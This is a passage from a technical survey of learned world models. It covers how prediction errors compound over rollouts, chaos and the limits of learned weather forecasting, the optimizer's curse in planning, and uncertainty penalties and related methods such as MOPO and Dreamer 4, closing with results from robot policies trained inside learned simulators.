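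The theorems also assume that an agent can succeed at many long tasks, which is itself in question. They show that such an agent's policy encodes an accurate model. So where no agent can learn an accurate model, none can succeed in this way. Richens and colleagues accept this, and expect agents with guaranteed success to be limited to "solvable" domains, where learning the dynamics and planning far ahead are both feasible. Elsewhere, they say, an agent will have to keep learning as it acts. This concedes something to Brooks, because such an agent has to keep consulting the world.

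The theorem does not cover an office, where the robot cannot see the bolt in the door, the caretaker may change the locking hours, and no sequence of actions will restore a cup the robot has broken. Richens and colleagues think that agents probably face stricter limits in such conditions, but they have not proved this.

The taxi networks' failures on detours are consistent with this, because producing valid routes on ordinary trips is not the same as having a low failure rate over a varied set of goals. On a street map, a legal turn always leads to the same intersection, so every transition probability $P$ is 0 or 1, $P(1-P)$ is zero, and the theorem's bound allows no error. A network that met the theorem's conditions would have to encode the map exactly, but the networks trained on sensible routes did not meet those conditions. A developer who wants to infer an accurate model from an agent's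 success therefore has to measure that success on deliberately varied goals, including some that force the agent off its usual routes.

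## How prediction errors grow over time

A policy that succeeds at long tasks must encode accurate transition probabilities, but a model that is accurate for one step can still be badly wrong after a hundred. Error grows during a rollout because the model adds a little at every step and the world's dynamics may amplify the error already there.

Suppose a model predicts a position, and let $E_t$ be its error after $t$ steps. If the model adds at most $e$ per step, and the world multiplies the gap between two nearby positions by at most $L$ per step, then

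$$E_{t+1} \le L\,E_t + e.$$

If a model starts with no error and adds up to 1 mm per step, the limit on its total error depends on $L$, the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. For a robot rolling across a level floor, $L$ is about 1, because two robots that start 1 mm apart and receive the same commands stay 1 mm apart, so the error after 20 steps is at most 20 mm. For a ball settling into the bottom of a bowl, $L$ is below 1, and at 0.8 the error never exceeds 5 mm. For a pole tipping over, $L$ is above 1, and at 1.2 the error can reach 187 mm after 20 steps.

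Better training can reduce $e$. It usually can't change $L$, which depends on the world and on the quantities the model describes.

### The simulation lemma

An agent usually needs to predict rewards rather than positions. In 2002 Kearns and Singh proved the simulation lemma, the standard result on how one-step errors affect the predicted value of a policy. A common version measures the one-step error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. If the model gives a door a 97% chance of opening and the true chance is 98%, the distance is 0.01.

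Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such distance for any state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model predicts them correctly. No value can then exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $V$ be the policy's value in the world and $\hat{V}$ its value in the model, and let $p$ and $\hat{p}$ be the probabilities of the next state $s'$ under the policy. The difference in value at a state $s$ is

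$$\hat{V}(s) - V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(\hat{p}(s') - p(s')\big)\hat{V}(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\big(\hat{V}(s') - V(s')\big).$$

The first sum is the effect of predicting the next state wrongly. At most $\varepsilon$ of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it changes the value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the average difference in value at the next state, which cannot exceed the largest difference at any state. If $D$ is that largest difference, then

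$$D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing. The regret bound for merged states is twice as large because it allows for errors about two policies.

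*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the transition function are more serious than errors in predicted rewards because of the square in the denominator. An error of 0.01 in every reward adds up to at most 1 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

### Why the bound is often loose

Part of the 99 comes from the way the proof counts errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so that after 150 steps it has misplaced 150%. In fact, at least 99% of the probability that is still correct stays correct at each step, which leaves at least 37% after 100 steps. Counting this way gives

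$$|\hat{V} - V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

or 49.7 instead of 99.

This bound cannot be tightened without extra assumptions, because the following case reaches it. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model includes a 1% chance per step of a permanent breakdown. The true value is 100, and the model's value is 50.3.

Most errors do less damage than this because they don't lead to a permanent stay in the worst possible state. If a broken robot had a 50% chance of restarting at each step, the same 1% error would change the value by only about 2.

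Errors also matter only in states that the policy visits. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) states the lemma with the error averaged over those states. The bound, as a share of the largest possible value, then grows in proportion to the horizon. Jiang notes that almost every method that learns from single steps does at least this badly, including many that use no model. It is therefore puzzling that learned models have an especially poor reputation for compounding error.

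His explanation is that most of them don't meet the lemma's condition. Many networks output a single next state, and training minimises its distance from the real one. A model that is always 1 mm off has a small error by this measure, but its total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because its predicted state never exactly matches the real one. The 1 mm error does no harm where nearby states have similar values, as they do for a robot crossing an empty floor, but it matters if it makes a gripper miss a cup's handle.

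A predicted picture can be a small distance from the true one and still show something that could never occur. Jiang cites experiments by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels often produced such pictures, and their errors then accumulated badly. The model has to predict the next step from a picture unlike anything in its training data, so the error it adds at each step can grow along the rollout.

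### Training on longer rollouts

Since Lobel and Parr's bound is already tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how developers train models. One option is to train a model partly on rollouts, as the RoboJEPA researchers did, so it can learn to correct its typical mistakes.

*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) explains that developers of driving-video models often train them on short clips and then use them to generate much longer sequences, in which small faults build up. Epona, one of the systems the paper reviews, reduces this drift by including chains of predictions in its training.

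Longer training rollouts can blur a model's predictions. Suppose a door swings open to 90 degrees half the time and otherwise stays shut. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is 45 degrees, which never happens. The further ahead a model predicts, the more outcomes it has to average over. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) notes that training on forecasts several days long has this effect on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. A model that outputs probabilities for several outcomes can avoid the blur, but it is harder to train.

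Memory also limits the length of training rollouts, because the computer has to trace each error back through every step. Vonich and Hakim did a similar calculation with a small version of GraphCast and could run no more than 128 steps on a processor with 80 GB of memory.

Developers can also discourage a network from amplifying errors. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models of linked parts, such as software agents and the tools they use. Its training method combines rollouts with spectral regularization, which generally limits how much a network can enlarge differences in its input. The paper reports more stable long rollouts with no loss of one-step accuracy. But this limit would be a mistake for the tipping pole, where small differences really do grow.

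### Short rollouts from real states

Another remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) introduced MBPO, which stores the real states an agent has visited, starts a rollout of a few steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. Two hundred rollouts of five steps produce as much training data as one rollout of a thousand steps, but no predicted state is more than five steps from a real one.

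Janner and colleagues derived a worst-case bound, which implied that the agent should not use the model at all. They then measured how well their models predicted the results of new policies and found the errors small enough to justify short rollouts. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method, MBPO, did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

Short rollouts leave out everything that happens after they end. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that what they omit still matters for any decision with later consequences. If the delivery robot's rollouts cover five seconds, they can't include a locked door 40 seconds away. The robot then needs a separate estimate of how good each rollout's final state is, and that estimate can also be wrong. The same survey cites a later method, MACURA, which does not assume that a model is equally accurate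 everywhere. A rollout length that is safe in an empty corridor may be too long near a door.

Replanning after each new observation also keeps predictions closer to reality. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends regularly using new observations in this way, especially for tasks that involve contact. When a gripper touches a cup, a tiny difference in position can determine whether the cup moves.

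### How long generated worlds stay consistent

Developers of interactive video models usually report how long a scene stays consistent rather than how fast its errors grow. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, the model behind Project Genie, in August 2025, it said that scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory goes back about one minute. If a user looks away from a picture on a wall and looks back within that minute, the picture should still be there and look the same.

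These descriptions come from the developer, and Project Genie limits its scenes to 60 seconds. A scene can also stay consistent while showing the wrong effect of a push. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* finds that researchers still have no agreed way to relate the visual quality of long driving videos to collisions or leaving the road.

Several papers from 2026 distinguish kinds of failure that can all look like drift. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) presents a model whose predicted person may slide across the floor after about 3 or 4 seconds, although the limbs stay coordinated. This is compounding error, which a fixed reference point in the room would help correct. When the person's intention is unclear, the model instead predicts several possible movements. Its uncertainty also grows faster for unusual movements such as acrobatics, which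 were missing from its training data. More data could reduce the uncertainty about acrobatics, but not about an intention the person has not yet shown.

*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) proposes a further cause, which it calls kinematic fallback. A model may represent positions and speeds but not the forces that change them, so it continues the present motion even when conditions change. If a walking robot steps onto ice, for example, the model would predict another normal step. Such a model may pass tests on short rollouts in familiar conditions, but shortening its rollouts would not solve the problem. The evidence comes from one trained model of a simulated walker, though the network that learned Kepler's ellipses but not Newton's force had a similar weakness.

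*Towards Safe World Models* also treats misplaced confidence as a separate failure. A model's uncertainty is not harmful in itself if it matches the size and frequency of the model's errors. If the uncertainty estimate is accurate but the planner doesn't use it, the failure is in the planner.

Developers can start to separate these causes by running the model from real states and measuring its error at each step. A large error on the first step points to a fault in the one-step model. If the error starts small and grows along the rollout, they can train on longer rollouts or observe the real state more often. But the error may also grow because the environment itself is hard to predict, in which case even a perfect model would have it.

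### Chaos and the value of better measurements

In a chaotic system, two almost identical states move apart exponentially on average. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the rate at which they separate:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\; \lim_{\delta_0 \to 0}\; \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the difference at the start and $\delta_t$ is the difference after time $t$. While the difference is small, it grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, so it doubles every $(\ln 2)/\lambda$. If $\Delta$ is the largest error a user can accept, a perfect model gives useful forecasts for a time

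$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Suppose errors double every day and the user can accept an error 100 times as large as the initial error. The forecast is then useful for 6.6 days. Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately adds 3.3 days, and a further tenfold improvement adds only another 3.3 days.

This formula sets no absolute limit on prediction, since a forecaster who measured the initial state accurately enough could predict as far ahead as desired. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere has such a limit, however small the initial error.

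Small motions in the air change faster than large ones. An error in the position of a few clouds soon spoils the forecast for nearby clouds, then for a group of storms, and eventually for weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Better instruments let forecasters measure smaller motions, but errors in those motions spread faster.

In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, the time an error takes to spread to motions twice as large is proportional to their size to the power 2/3. Each stage therefore takes 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. If the last stage takes 5 days, which is an illustrative figure, the total is

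$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}.$$

Instruments that measure motions down to about a thousandth the size of the largest already allow forecasts of 13.4 days. Measuring everything smaller would add about 3 hours. If errors took the same time to grow through every stage, the total forecast time would have no limit, and better measurements would always extend the forecast by a useful amount.

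Vonich and Hakim point out that Lorenz's equations left out some important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged. They trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every 5 days. In more recent simulations that include those processes, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 days in the tropics.

### What learned weather forecasts have achieved

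Weather is the best-measured test of learned models in a chaotic system, because forecasters can compare predictions with the outcome every day. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a learned model, AIFS, alongside those from IFS, which solves physical equations. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors were 5 to 15% lower than those of IFS for most variables up to 15 days ahead. AIFS could forecast rain and snow up to a day further ahead than IFS with the same accuracy.

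Forecast accuracy varies with the quantity being predicted. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than IFS but tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF also runs an ensemble version of AIFS, which makes many forecasts from slightly different starting states to estimate probabilities. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports improvements of up to 25% over the conventional ensemble, but worse temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere. Near the ground, the learned ensemble was better for temperature and worse for wind speed, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. Haiden (2026) reported in a talk that the learned ensemble typically made 10 to 20% fewer large errors in winter temperatures five days ahead outside the tropics, though it was not always better in Europe.

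In *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, Jacobs (2025) reported a larger advantage, based on a preliminary count from the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. Across 13 storms, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main conventional US model. But the count left out ECMWF's conventional model, which has usually been at least as accurate as the official US forecasts.

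For most weather, then, learned models have extended the range of forecasts by about a day. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the US weather agency NOAA estimates a similar gain of up to 18 to 24 hours for its own models. Learned models still depend on physics-based ones, which combine past observations into the complete maps of the atmosphere used for training. A NOAA official attributes much of the learned models' skill to these data. Results for familiar weather also don't show how well the models predict unprecedented storms, the concern raised by the experiment that withheld strong cyclones from training.

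### The missing butterfly effect

A model can forecast accurately even if its errors do not grow as they do in the atmosphere. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested error growth in Pangu-Weather, a learned model that had slightly outperformed ECMWF's conventional one. The butterfly effect in the title is the very rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described in 1969. Selz and Craig ran sets of forecasts from starting states that differed by as much as the uncertainty in today's measurements, then reduced the differences to a thousandth of that size.

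When the initial differences were larger, Pangu-Weather behaved much like ICON, a model that solves physical equations. Differences in wind speed doubled about every 20 hours in ICON. In Pangu-Weather, they shrank during the first day, then grew slightly faster than in ICON.

When the starting conditions differed only slightly, ICON's forecasts moved apart extremely fast during the first few hours, then more slowly. Pangu-Weather's forecasts moved apart at almost the same slow rate as they had with larger starting differences. After three days, the squared wind differences between them were about 100,000 times too small. If Pangu-Weather were right, better measurements could extend the range of weather forecasts without limit.

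This fault has little effect on ordinary forecasts, because today's starting errors are large enough for the slower kind of growth to dominate. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate once those errors fell to 10 or 20% of their present size. But their experiment shows that researchers can't use Pangu-Weather to find out how predictable the atmosphere is. The experiment covered forecasts from only one date, however, and compared Pangu-Weather with another model rather than with the atmosphere.

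In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig tested six learned or partly learned models. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Errors grew rapidly at first in some models, but this growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the same model ran on a different type of processor.

Training data for weather models leave out small, fast motions. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a network can learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without representing the motions themselves. This would explain both some of the models' accuracy and why errors in the small motions cannot grow and spread.

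One test of this used Lorenz 96, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on all the variables at every time step. The first network's Lyapunov exponent was about an eighth of the true one. Leaving out the fast variables had reduced $L$.

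Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. Running the physical equations backwards makes tiny errors grow very quickly, but a network trained to predict backwards remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a forecasting network. This is further evidence that such networks learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

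The version of Pangu-Weather that predicts 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that predicts one hour at a time was skilful for 2.0 days. The hourly version's errors also grew in a way that looked more like the butterfly effect. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and can add error at each one.

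### Skill beyond two weeks, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether a better starting state could keep a learned weather model's forecast accurate for longer than the usual limit. They ran GraphCast from 732 start times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

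This reduced the average squared error ten days ahead by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, skill lasted 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions. Some skill remained statistically detectable until day 33.

Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states using the weather that the model was supposed to predict, and they have no way to find such states in advance, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The forecasts they fitted to only 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew the weather up to day 14 could start a new forecast from there.

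The adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own errors as well as errors in the starting state. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. The squared error of its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the correction therefore carried over, but much of it may have been specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which may explain some of the difference.

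Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz's argument implies. Because they compared GraphCast with real weather, the model's smoothness alone does not explain how it could follow that weather for a month. But they chose the starting state to make GraphCast fit a known outcome, so that state isn't necessarily close to the true one, and the experiment leaves open whether anyone could have predicted that month's weather.

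### When the equations are slightly wrong

Forecasters usually deal with chaos by predicting probabilities. They run a model from many possible starting states and count how often each outcome occurs. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley, Du and colleagues (2014) argued that this can fail because of structural model error, which is error in the form of a model's equations rather than in its starting data.

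Their example is a fish population, where $x$ is its size as a share of the largest possible size. A modeller uses the first equation below, while the real population follows the second:

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)\big[0.98 + 0.08\,x_t(1-x_t)\big].$$

Given the same starting population, the modeller's equation and the true equation give results that differ by at most 0.005 after one step. But the modeller's equation is chaotic, and errors double on average at each step. Suppose the population starts somewhere between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and the modeller knows the exact probability of every value in that range. After eight steps, the model gives a 100% probability that the population is between 0.42 and 0.48, when it is actually between 0.32 and 0.37.

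Running the model from more starting states would only reproduce the wrong probabilities. Frigg and colleagues pointed out that a bookmaker who used such probabilities to set odds could go bankrupt. They concluded that having nearly correct equations is not enough reason to base decisions on a chaotic model's probabilities. Frigg and other colleagues have raised similar objections to detailed projections of Britain's local climate.

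Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* that an example about fish doesn't show that errors in a climate model ruin the particular predictions scientists want from it. Whether the errors do so depends on their size, the period and the question, so a critic has to examine the actual model. A general warning about nonlinear equations gives no reason to distrust one projection more than another.

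The fish example shows that a model's usefulness depends on which quantity is being predicted. The model is useless for predicting the population at step eight, but its long-run average is 0.500, close to the true average of about 0.498. Climate projections mostly concern averages and other statistics over many years. Frigg and colleagues are therefore right that nearly correct equations don't guarantee good probabilities. But this alone doesn't discredit a climate model, as Winsberg and Goodwin rightly argue.

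Learned models have structural error too, because a network's function never exactly matches the process that produced its data. Some may predict averages well under the conditions in their training data but fail when those conditions change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite simple learned models that lacked some variables and failed to reproduce a system's response to outside influences. A rise in greenhouse gases is one such influence on the climate, and a model that gets today's averages right could still be wrong about the resulting warming.

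## How planning exploits errors in the model

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome. That plan may be good, or the model may overestimate it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model greatly overestimates. The model's average error on typical plans may therefore understate its error on the chosen plan.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

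Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the model's estimate of each plan has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but about one error in a hundred is above 2.3, so among 100 plans at least one usually looks worth more than 2. The plan with the highest estimate appears to be worth 1.5 on average when there are 10 plans, 2.5 when there are 100, and 3.2 when there are 1,000.

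*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. The Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the paper in which the best-looking of three worthless options appears to be worth 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's other figures, but still found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart.

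When all plans are worth 0, the overestimate does no harm, because no other plan would have been better. If we add a familiar plan that is worth 1 and that the model estimates exactly, a planner comparing it with one worthless plan chooses wrongly 16% of the time. With 10 worthless plans it chooses wrongly 82% of the time, and with 100 almost always, so in this case a longer search gives a worse result.

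Smith and Winkler used a Bayesian analysis, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out. In a simple version, the true values of plans vary around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$, and the error in an estimate $V$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. The best guess at the plan's true value is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,V.$$

If $\tau$ is 1, an estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.3. An estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second plan is now the better choice. The correction works only if the planner has a measure of each estimate's uncertainty.

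A learned model's errors are rarely independent. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected overestimate is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as large as it would be with independent errors, so at a correlation of 0.75 the best of 1,000 worthless plans appears to be worth 1.6 instead of 3.2. At a correlation of 1, the model is wrong by the same amount about every plan, so it still ranks them correctly.

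Shared errors do more harm when they affect only one kind of plan. If the delivery robot's model overestimates the chance that a push will open a door, every plan that includes a push scores too high, however many plans the planner compares. The error also stays the same until someone retrains the model, so planning again from the same state will not average it out.

### Plans that lead away from the data

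Errors are usually larger in states that the training data do not cover, and a planner that scores plans only by their predicted outcomes does not penalize those states. Suppose 990 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, 10 unfamiliar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and every plan is actually worth 0. On average, the best familiar plan appears to be worth about 1.6 and the best unfamiliar one about 4.6. The planner therefore picks an unfamiliar plan about 97% of the time, even though only 1% of the plans are unfamiliar.

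The same thing can happen when developers train a policy inside a model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. As training changes the policy, its actions drift from those in the recordings and the model's predictions become less reliable. The model may then show a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss, and training will reward the policy for it. Jiang and colleagues call such mismatches hallucinations.

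Some models overestimate success even before any search. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared a standard robot world model with a physics simulator on 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The best-fit line implies that a policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. This happened because the model generated completed tasks after failed grasps. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks look easier than they were on a real robot, although that comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy.

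### Penalising uncertainty

Developers often estimate a model's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. A planner can use this estimate.

1. Give every network the same state and action.
2. Compare the predicted next states.
3. Subtract a penalty from the predicted reward if the predictions disagree.
4. Choose the plan with the highest total after the penalties.

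PETS, a planner that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, averages the predicted rewards over an ensemble without subtracting a penalty. Averaging helps if the networks make different errors. With five networks and independent errors, the best of 1,000 worthless plans appears to be worth 1.4 instead of 3.2. If the networks share half the variance of their errors, the figure is 2.5, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 2.3.

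*MOPO* (2020) adds a penalty. In the general form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the agent receives

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO does not measure disagreement. Each network outputs a standard deviation along with its prediction, and $u$ is the largest of these. In MOPO's experiments, agents with either kind of penalty did significantly better than agents with none. The two kinds did about equally well on standard tests, but disagreement did worse on tasks that took the agent outside its data.

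The simulation lemma shows when such a penalty is safe. With rewards between 0 and 1, a one-step error of $\varepsilon(s,a)$ changes the value by at most $\gamma\varepsilon(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$. If $\lambda u(s,a)$ is at least that large for every state and action, a policy's penalized value cannot exceed its true value.

In practice, nobody knows $\varepsilon$. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO replaces the bound with a rule of thumb based on the ensemble. The full penalty would also be too large to be useful. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 1% requires a penalty of 0.99 per step, which cancels almost all of the maximum reward. Developers therefore tune $\lambda$ by trial and error and give up the guarantee.

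The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose network $i$ predicts $y + b + e_i$, where $y$ is the truth, $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_i$ is the network's own error. Disagreement depends only on the $e_i$. If everyone in the corridor recordings had a key, every network will predict that the door opens, and the penalty will be close to zero. The planner now searches for plans with high predicted reward and little disagreement, so the errors most likely to remain in the plans it chooses are those that the networks share.

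*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that it is hard to make a network's uncertainty estimates match its real errors, and that they have to match even for policies unlike those that produced the data. It cites researchers who got better results by dropping the uncertainty estimates and lowering the estimated values of actions instead.

A stricter form of pessimism is to treat everything outside the known region as bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOReL, a method that builds a pessimistic version of the environment to discourage the agent from leaving that region. This assumes that the known region contains a good enough plan and that the agent can tell where the region ends. For example, a delivery robot that has only taken a detour might never try a door that could give it a shorter route.

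Penalties can even keep an agent from performing as well as the behaviour in its training data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the data include expert behaviour.

Recent video models use similar penalties. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to give each generated clip a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1, then multiplies the predicted reward by $1-\alpha H$. Average success on simulated tasks rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of Jiang and colleagues' method. But Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each group of tasks after comparing results on those same tasks, which may account for some of the 2.8-point lead. The scoring network learned from recorded actions, so it may become less reliable as the policy changes.

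### Staying near the recordings: Dreamer 4

Another approach is to penalise the policy for acting differently from the people in the recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses this penalty in Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its hardest task was to find a diamond, which requires a series of tools made from wood, stone and iron. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one.

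Dreamer 4 never practised in the game. Hafner and colleagues first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of play recorded by contractors. They then trained a policy to imitate the players on 20 tasks, together with a network that predicts rewards. Finally, they improved the policy inside the model, with rollouts that started from recorded situations. During this stage, they penalised the policy $\pi$ for departing from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, $\pi_0$. In each state $s$, the penalty is

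$$0.3 \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

If the imitation policy chooses an action 1% of the time and the new policy always chooses it, the sum is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The penalty grows without limit as the imitation policy's probability of choosing that action approaches zero.

Hafner and colleagues also guarded against optimistic predictions. Half of their training mixture consisted of sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks, and they trained the policy to imitate those sequences. They trained the model's predictions only on the other half, which they drew evenly from all the recordings.

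Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games in new, randomly generated worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found diamonds. An imitation policy built on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 also did better than its own imitation policy, especially on the harder items, so training inside the world model improved performance beyond what copying the players achieved.

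The agent had help from a fixed sequence of prompts that specified which task to attempt next, and from examples of the tasks in the recordings. A person acting inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. The model was still imperfect, because it kept only 9.6 seconds of context and sometimes changed items in the player's inventory.

Agents that practiced in the game itself found diamonds more reliably. All the agents in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes an earlier version of Dreamer, found them within 100 million steps. Those agents had simpler controls and received their inventory as data, so the two results are not directly comparable.

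Staying near the recordings relies on the recorded players having sometimes taken the right actions. A policy held close to theirs will rarely find a method that none of them used. The penalty also applies to each action separately, so over 24,000 actions many small departures can still lead to a situation that appears in none of the recordings.

### Collecting data where plans fail

If real trials are practical, developers can let the policy act in the world, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. They can then improve the policy in the updated model and repeat the process. Jiang and colleagues completed this cycle once. In simulated tests, they trained the first model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, then added 1,000 attempts by the improved policy to the training data.

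In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that training a policy in their model left its success at closing a drawer unchanged at 62%. They then collected about 100 real attempts at each of four tasks and retrained the model, and a policy trained in the new version closed the drawer 95% of the time. Without the new data, training in the original model from a single picture of the test scene raised success to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally fell.

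Retraining the model on the results of executed plans corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. The agent tries plans that the model overestimates and records their failure, but it never chooses plans that the model underestimates, so those errors remain. Pessimism makes this worse by steering the agent away from the places where new data would be most useful. Retraining also assumes that a failed plan does no serious damage. Even then, each improvement in the policy can lead it to exploit a new error in the model.

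### Robots trained in learned simulators

In 2026, several groups trained policies inside learned models and then tested them on real robots. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) extended the WoVR method to several cameras and longer tasks. Every study in the table started with a policy trained by imitation.

| Study | Real tasks | Trials per task | Average success before | Average success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
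| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 3 | 30 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 3 | 30 | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4 | 50 | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 | 20 | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | 20 | 67.5% | 80.0% |

These successes happened on real robots, so the models' overestimates cannot have inflated them. Some of the differences are small, though. Chen and colleagues' robot succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts instead of 27, which could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues report an improvement of up to 18 times, but this figure comes from one task, putting a toy eggplant in a sink, where success rose from 4% to 72%.

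A learned model can greatly reduce how much practice a policy needs in the environment itself. On simulated tasks, Jiang and colleagues gave each method the same 2,500 attempts in the environment. Training the policy directly on these attempts raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. Using them to train a model, and then training the policy inside that model, raised success to 69.5%.

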